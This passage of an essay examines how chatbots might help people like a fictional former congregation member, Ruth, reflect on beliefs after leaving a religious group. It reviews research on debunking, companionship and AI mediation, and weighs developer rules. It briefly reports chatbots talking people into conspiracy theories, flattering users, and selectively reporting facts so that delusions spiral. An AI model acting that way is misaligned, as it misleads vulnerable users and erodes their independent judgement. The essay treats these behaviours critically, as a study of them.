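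### Whether anyone should prevent it

Another reply to Shlegeris is that AI developers' published rules, which require models to be objective, would not let a community use AI to shield itself from the truth. A different reader doubted that the rules would prevent this, because they let whoever sets up a chatbot restrict what it discusses. Shlegeris adds that companies compete to please their users, so people could pay for a model that agrees with them unless governments banned such models. He does not think AI companies should decide how much exposure to other views their customers need, and he considers it illiberal to make everyone follow an approved path of reflection.

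His scenario extends American parents' existing freedom to teach their children at home. Moschella (2020) argues in *Parental Rights* that the state must respect parents' right to raise children as they think best unless it has a truly compelling interest and a narrowly designed policy. On this view, forcing schools to expose children to values that conflict with those at home violates that right. Some religious parents would resist even a mild requirement. Chalcedon's *A Quiet Threat to Homeschooling* objects that a proposal by the political theorist Rob Reich would make parents bring corrupt ideas into their own homes.

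A parent's freedom here is also power over the child. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* points out that children have no realistic way to leave, and that their interest in judging for themselves how to live matters as much as their parents' does. Kunzman (2012), in *Education, Schooling, and Children's Rights*, seeks a compromise in which the state enforces a modest set of educational rights but otherwise stays out of family life. If AI made isolation far more complete, those rights might have to include some contact with people outside the community, which children have so far tended to get anyway as they grew up.

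For adults, it matters who controls the filter. Someone who installs one to block manipulative advertising, or arguments she would rather not hear, does so freely and can remove it if she changes her mind. The experiments in which chatbots raised people's belief in conspiracy theories show that the risk is real. But a filter that notifies the elders, and that Ruth cannot remove without them finding out, protects their authority as well as her beliefs. A law could guarantee every adult a private way to reach people and chatbots outside the community without dictating anyone's beliefs. Extending it to children would be harder, because parents could fairly object that a manipulator would use the same private channel.

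## What AI-assisted reflection would have to supply

Some people already use chatbots to examine their own beliefs and values, as Malki did while leaving her Hasidic community. To help Ruth the way a good friend outside her community might, AI-assisted reflection would have to supply some of the same four things: testimony she can trust, a test of her reasoning, somewhere to belong, and recognition of the person she is becoming. There is much better evidence that it can supply the first two than the last two.

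### Testimony and tests of reasoning

The debunking trials suggest that people will accept an AI's testimony, at least when nobody has warned them about that AI. That doesn't mean they should, since chatbots were about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them.

Ruth can judge her colleague partly by what he gives up to help her, but a chatbot gives up nothing, so she can infer little about its makers' motives from its helpfulness. She could check its answers instead, but a hundred correct bus times would give her no more reason to trust it if an untrustworthy system would also get them right. She would learn more by checking claims that a hostile system might get wrong, such as what the elders wrote in a particular booklet. If the chatbot gives her the page number, she can read the passage herself without having to trust the chatbot.

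That won't work for what happened at her meeting, because the chatbot has no testimony to offer. It can still test her reasoning, which takes no inside knowledge. It could ask what she would think if a workmate's employer produced minutes that contradicted the workmate's memory. It could also save her argument for trusting the elders' record and show it to her a month later as if a stranger had written it. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people rejected more of their bad arguments than their good ones when they thought the arguments were someone else's. To be honest with Ruth, though, the chatbot would have to tell her the argument was her own, and nobody seems to have tested whether the method works when people know this.

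The direct evidence that questioning by a chatbot helps is weak. The street-epistemology chatbot did no better than writing alone. A sycophantic chatbot would probably do worse than writing alone, because it would tell Ruth that her argument is brilliant.

### Belonging and recognition

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. That could matter a great deal in the months after leaving, when Gould's interviewees had nobody to turn to and some people go back. But feeling less lonely after a chat is a small part of belonging, and a chatbot cannot offer Ruth a spare room, introduce her to friends, or notice that she has stopped coming to dinner.

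A company can also change its AI companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed an AI companion's personality. Someone whose relatives have just stopped speaking to her would be poorly equipped to cope with another loss.

The larger worry is that talking to a chatbot might keep people from seeking human company. Two randomised trials bear on this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or voice, to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation at random but not the amount, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone used a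 chatbot, so the trial could not show how they would have fared without one.

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did have such a comparison. For three weeks, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games, and the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. The trial was short, and one of that size could miss a modest effect. Its participants also presumably already had friends and relatives. A chatbot would displace nothing on Ruth's first evening alone, but on another evening it might make it easier for her to stay home instead of going to a choir practice.

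Recognition is harder still for a chatbot to give. When Cottee's interviewees first told a friend that they were no longer Muslims, the friend could have been shocked, and would treat them differently afterwards. A chatbot will accept almost any description people give of themselves, and in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often added that the user was important. Recognition that anyone can get by asking is probably worth little. Still, a chatbot may be useful for rehearsal, and Malki used one to work out how to tell her parents that she was leaving. No trial appears to have tested whether such rehearsal helps people through a change of identity.

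### Helping people talk to one another

An AI could also support a relationship between two people instead of taking one person's place. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair discussion. It works as follows:

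1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chooses a winner as if the members had voted.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised one.

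The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The statements that did best included the minority's criticisms but still respected the majority's position.

That approach is sensible for writing a statement about public transport but risky for examining a doctrine. If Ruth joined such a discussion with four contented members of her congregation, the statement would mostly express their beliefs, and her own views might move towards it. People's agreement is evidence that a belief is true only if they had some independent way of finding out.

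An earlier experiment avoided this problem because its researchers did not seek agreement. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an AI suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase one person's messages before they were sent, and that person could ignore the suggestions. The conversations improved and the participants became less divided, but their views on guns did not change.

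Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) later used AI mediation outside the laboratory in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*. About 138 people took part between April and July 2024, and the process produced joint statements that at least 84% of each side supported. The study had no comparison group, and peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground.

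Ruth most needs help dealing with her aunt, who would probably refuse to take part. For families still in contact, an AI might help a former member and a believing parent agree on terms for seeing each other, such as not discussing doctrine at lunch. The gun control experiment suggests this could work without either of them changing their beliefs. It would also preserve their relationship, and many people postpone leaving the community to avoid losing such relationships.

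### Six design choices

A tool for someone in Ruth's position should help her examine whom she trusts as well as individual claims. She dismissed most of the evidence outsiders gave her because she had little trust in them, and in the 2024 debunking trial, belief in theories that the chatbot had not discussed barely fell. The tool could ask her to list her sources, what each had warned her about the others, which ones repeated one another, and what she had been able to check. It should include itself and its makers on the list. This is slow work, and it could go too far. Someone who has learned to doubt the elders, the newspapers and her own memory may end up trusting nobody, and so be unable to learn much from anyone.

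The tool should also show Ruth evidence against her view without waiting for her to ask. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, even a chatbot that never lied could cause delusional spirals by reporting whichever of two facts suited the user. Under the simulation's rules, reporting both facts every time would make spirals as rare as with an impartial chatbot. A real chatbot has more than two facts to choose from, so its makers still have to decide what counts as a fair selection. The rule has to apply in both directions, so if Ruth comes to believe the congregation never did anyone any good, the tool should mention the members who visit the sick. Users will like it less for this, judging by the participants who preferred the chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, and they can easily switch to one that agrees with them.

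To find residue, the tool could record which beliefs rested on others. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) models beliefs as a network that also includes evidence and what people think others expect of them. In this model, a change in one belief affects closely connected beliefs more than distant ones, and a change in a central belief can spread widely. When Ruth stops trusting the elders, the tool could go through what she learned from them and ask whether she has any other reason to believe each item. But she may not remember where a belief came from, and a confident suggestion from a chatbot could give her a false memory. The record would also list her private doubts, so she would need to be able to delete it. The tool should not assume that every inherited belief has to be removed, since she may want to keep some of them.

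Avoiding a ready-made replacement worldview is difficult. Guingrich and colleagues worry about "belief offloading", in which an AI's output causes someone to adopt a belief, she acts on it, and it becomes part of her wider set of beliefs. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to an expensive supermarket, and gradually comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops there. She may feel throughout that she made up her own mind. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. Their definition also covers beliefs that people take from institutions, and on that reading Ruth offloaded hers onto the congregation long before she used a chatbot. If an AI tool gave her a complete new outlook, she would be offloading her beliefs again, this time onto the tool.

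But people keep relying on a discredited explanation when they have nothing to put in its place, as the readers of the warehouse fire reports did. If the tool explains nothing, people may keep believing the elders' explanations. It could take one question at a time, such as why a prayer seemed to work, and give several explanations, saying who holds each. That would be less satisfying than a new creed, and some people would find one elsewhere.

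The tool should bring in other people, because it is worst at providing belonging and recognition. It might help Ruth write to a cousin who left years ago, or find a club that has nothing to do with religion. Some people it sends her to will have their own agenda. A group of former members could give her company but also teach her a standard story about her past. She may take a referral as a polite way of getting rid of her, especially if it comes every time she mentions being sad.

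Finally, the tool should leave the pace and the outcome to Ruth. Knott compares leaving religion with a model of how people unlearn routines at work, by the organisational researchers Marlena Fiol and Edward O'Connor. In the model, something unsettles a person, who then questions the old routine, lets go of it and experiments with a new one. These last three processes affect one another, and Knott finds that leavers go back and forth between them. Even those who leave voluntarily often feel powerless, or coerced by others, and a programme that pushed Ruth through stages would add to those feelings. Leaving the choice to her means she may decide to go back to the congregation, and the tool would have to help her think about that too. It will therefore sometimes help a person stay somewhere that harms her. It is reasonable to make an exception for immediate danger, but not for mere disagreement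 with her choice.

### A fear of hell

Suppose Ruth left the congregation three months ago. At two in the morning, she writes to a chatbot that she no longer believes what the elders taught, but she lies awake afraid that she will go to hell for leaving. She asks whether she is right to be afraid.

A flattering reply would tell her that she is brave, that her fear proves how badly the group hurt her, and that she has seen through something most people never question. Some of that may be true, and she might like this reply best, but it does not answer her question, and it gives her a story about herself that she did not ask for. If she wrote the next night that the elders may have been right, the same chatbot would probably praise her faithfulness. She might also come back for comfort every night, and a chatbot would give it each time she asked. Clinicians who treat obsessive fears warn that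 repeated reassurance can prolong them.

A debunking reply would give several hundred words of evidence against hell. It might explain how ideas of the afterlife changed over the centuries, how much religions disagree about it, and which of the elders' other predictions had failed. This could help if she fears hell because of a factual claim she has never heard disputed. But nobody can check whether hell exists the way they can check the temperature of burning steel, so the chatbot may present a contested theological position as a correction. It may also assume that she wants to give up religion, when she may only have wanted to leave this congregation.

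An argument could convince her that the congregation's doctrine is probably false and still leave her lying awake, afraid of hell. Say she thinks there is a 95% chance that leavers go to hell if the doctrine is true, and a 2% chance if it is false. When she gave the doctrine a probability of 0.9, her probability of going to hell for leaving was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 86%. Now that she gives it 0.1, that probability should be 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 11%. If she says it feels more like 40%, either she has another reason to expect hell or part of the old belief has remained without a reason, and it is worth finding out which. But even if she revises her beliefs perfectly, she could remain afraid, because an 11% chance of eternal punishment is still frightening.

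A reflective reply would first ask whether she wants to think about this now or would rather sleep. If she wanted to think, it could ask whether she expects hell or is afraid without expecting it. It could ask who first told her about hell, which of their other teachings she has since rejected, and whether she would have any reason to believe in hell without them. It might mention that some religious traditions teach eternal punishment and others reject it, and that many former members describe nights like this one. It could then suggest someone she might tell in the morning.

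The reflective reply seems the best of the three, but it can also go wrong. Questions at two in the morning may keep her dwelling on the fear for hours. Leading questions can steer her as firmly as a lecture, and she is less likely to notice. She also asked a direct question, so it would be evasive for the chatbot to answer only with more questions. If she asks for its view, it should give it and say how sure it can reasonably be. If her fear is part of an illness, she needs a clinician more than a better conversation. Nobody seems to have compared replies like these among people who have recently left a group, so the reflective one is preferred here on the basis of argument.

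### What developers' rules require

Two leading developers publish documents on how their models should treat users' judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aimed to maximise their autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which requires more than giving users what they request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

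*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to AI-assisted reflection. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully, and to raise these when appropriate. But the model must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. A model that expects Ruth to stop believing in hell could therefore give her reasons to doubt it, but could not proceed as if she had stopped. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Ruth's question at two in the morning is difficult because comfort, honesty and respect for her choices may each call for a different reply.

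OpenAI also wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company doesn't want them to tell people what they want to hear. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective.

Anthropic uses an equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, to train its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. They reason that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all one way could affect a whole society. They rule out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses, but also reject vague answers given to avoid controversy.

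Askell and colleagues propose that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone comes for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that is not in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

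Checking whether someone endorses their reliance on Claude works well when they use it for code, but less well when they use it for reflection itself. If Ruth has let a chatbot do most of her thinking for a year, she may well endorse this for reasons the chatbot helped her find. Asking a friend who knew her before that year would be a better check.

Neither company's rules would stop a congregation from building a restricted chatbot. OpenAI lets developers set a perspective, and Askell and colleagues let businesses limit what Claude discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate reason, even an unstated one. But businesses may not have Claude deceive users in ways that could harm them, or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. So the congregation's app could probably decline to discuss other religions, but it probably couldn't tell Ruth lies about former members.

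Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The update was partly meant to guide people towards real-world support, and OpenAI also introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. These figures measure what the model wrote, not whether users then called anyone, which matters more for Ruth.

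### Objections

An AI that sets out to change people's beliefs may repeat the faults of deprogramming. It avoids the worst one, confinement, because the user can close the app. But deprogrammers also decided in advance what the person should conclude, and may have supplied the story she told afterwards, and a chatbot can do both even while being polite. If Ruth's worried parents paid for the tool and chose its instructions, she would have good reason to object even if all its facts were correct.

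Openness about the tool's aim would help, and it may not make the tool much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how far their belief fell. A tool could therefore state its aim at the start and let only the user set or change it. The chatbot would still have far more facts than the user and could keep arguing for much longer, so the user should also be able to ask for the best case for the other side.

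The opposite objection is that a tool with no aim of its own will do nothing. This may be true of belief change, since the street-epistemology chatbot added little to writing alone. But the number of beliefs people give up is a poor measure of reflection. Suppose the elders taught Ruth ten checkable claims, six false and four true. If she believes all ten, she is right about four. If a debunking chatbot persuades her to reject all ten, she is right about six. If a reflective one leads her to reject four of the false claims and keep the rest, she is right about eight, although she has changed her mind less than half as often. Researchers could score tools by whether people get better at telling a group's true claims from its false ones. A tool that scored no better than a notebook would not be worth using, even if it was respectful.

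Insiders may also distrust any AI made by outsiders, with some reason, because general chatbots treat some religions more favourably than others. Ruth would trust a chatbot that the elders approved, but it might send her questions back to them. A tool could instead work from sources the group already accepts. It could put two of the elders' own statements side by side, with dates and page numbers, and ask her what she makes of the difference. The elders could say the machine had forged the quotations, but she could look for the booklets on her own shelf and check.

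That would help only members who were already willing to open the app and could do so without being found out. Former members have less to fear from discovery, and many want help that no one near them can give. They are the more sensible first users, although some will still think of the elders' warning about chatbots each time they type a question.
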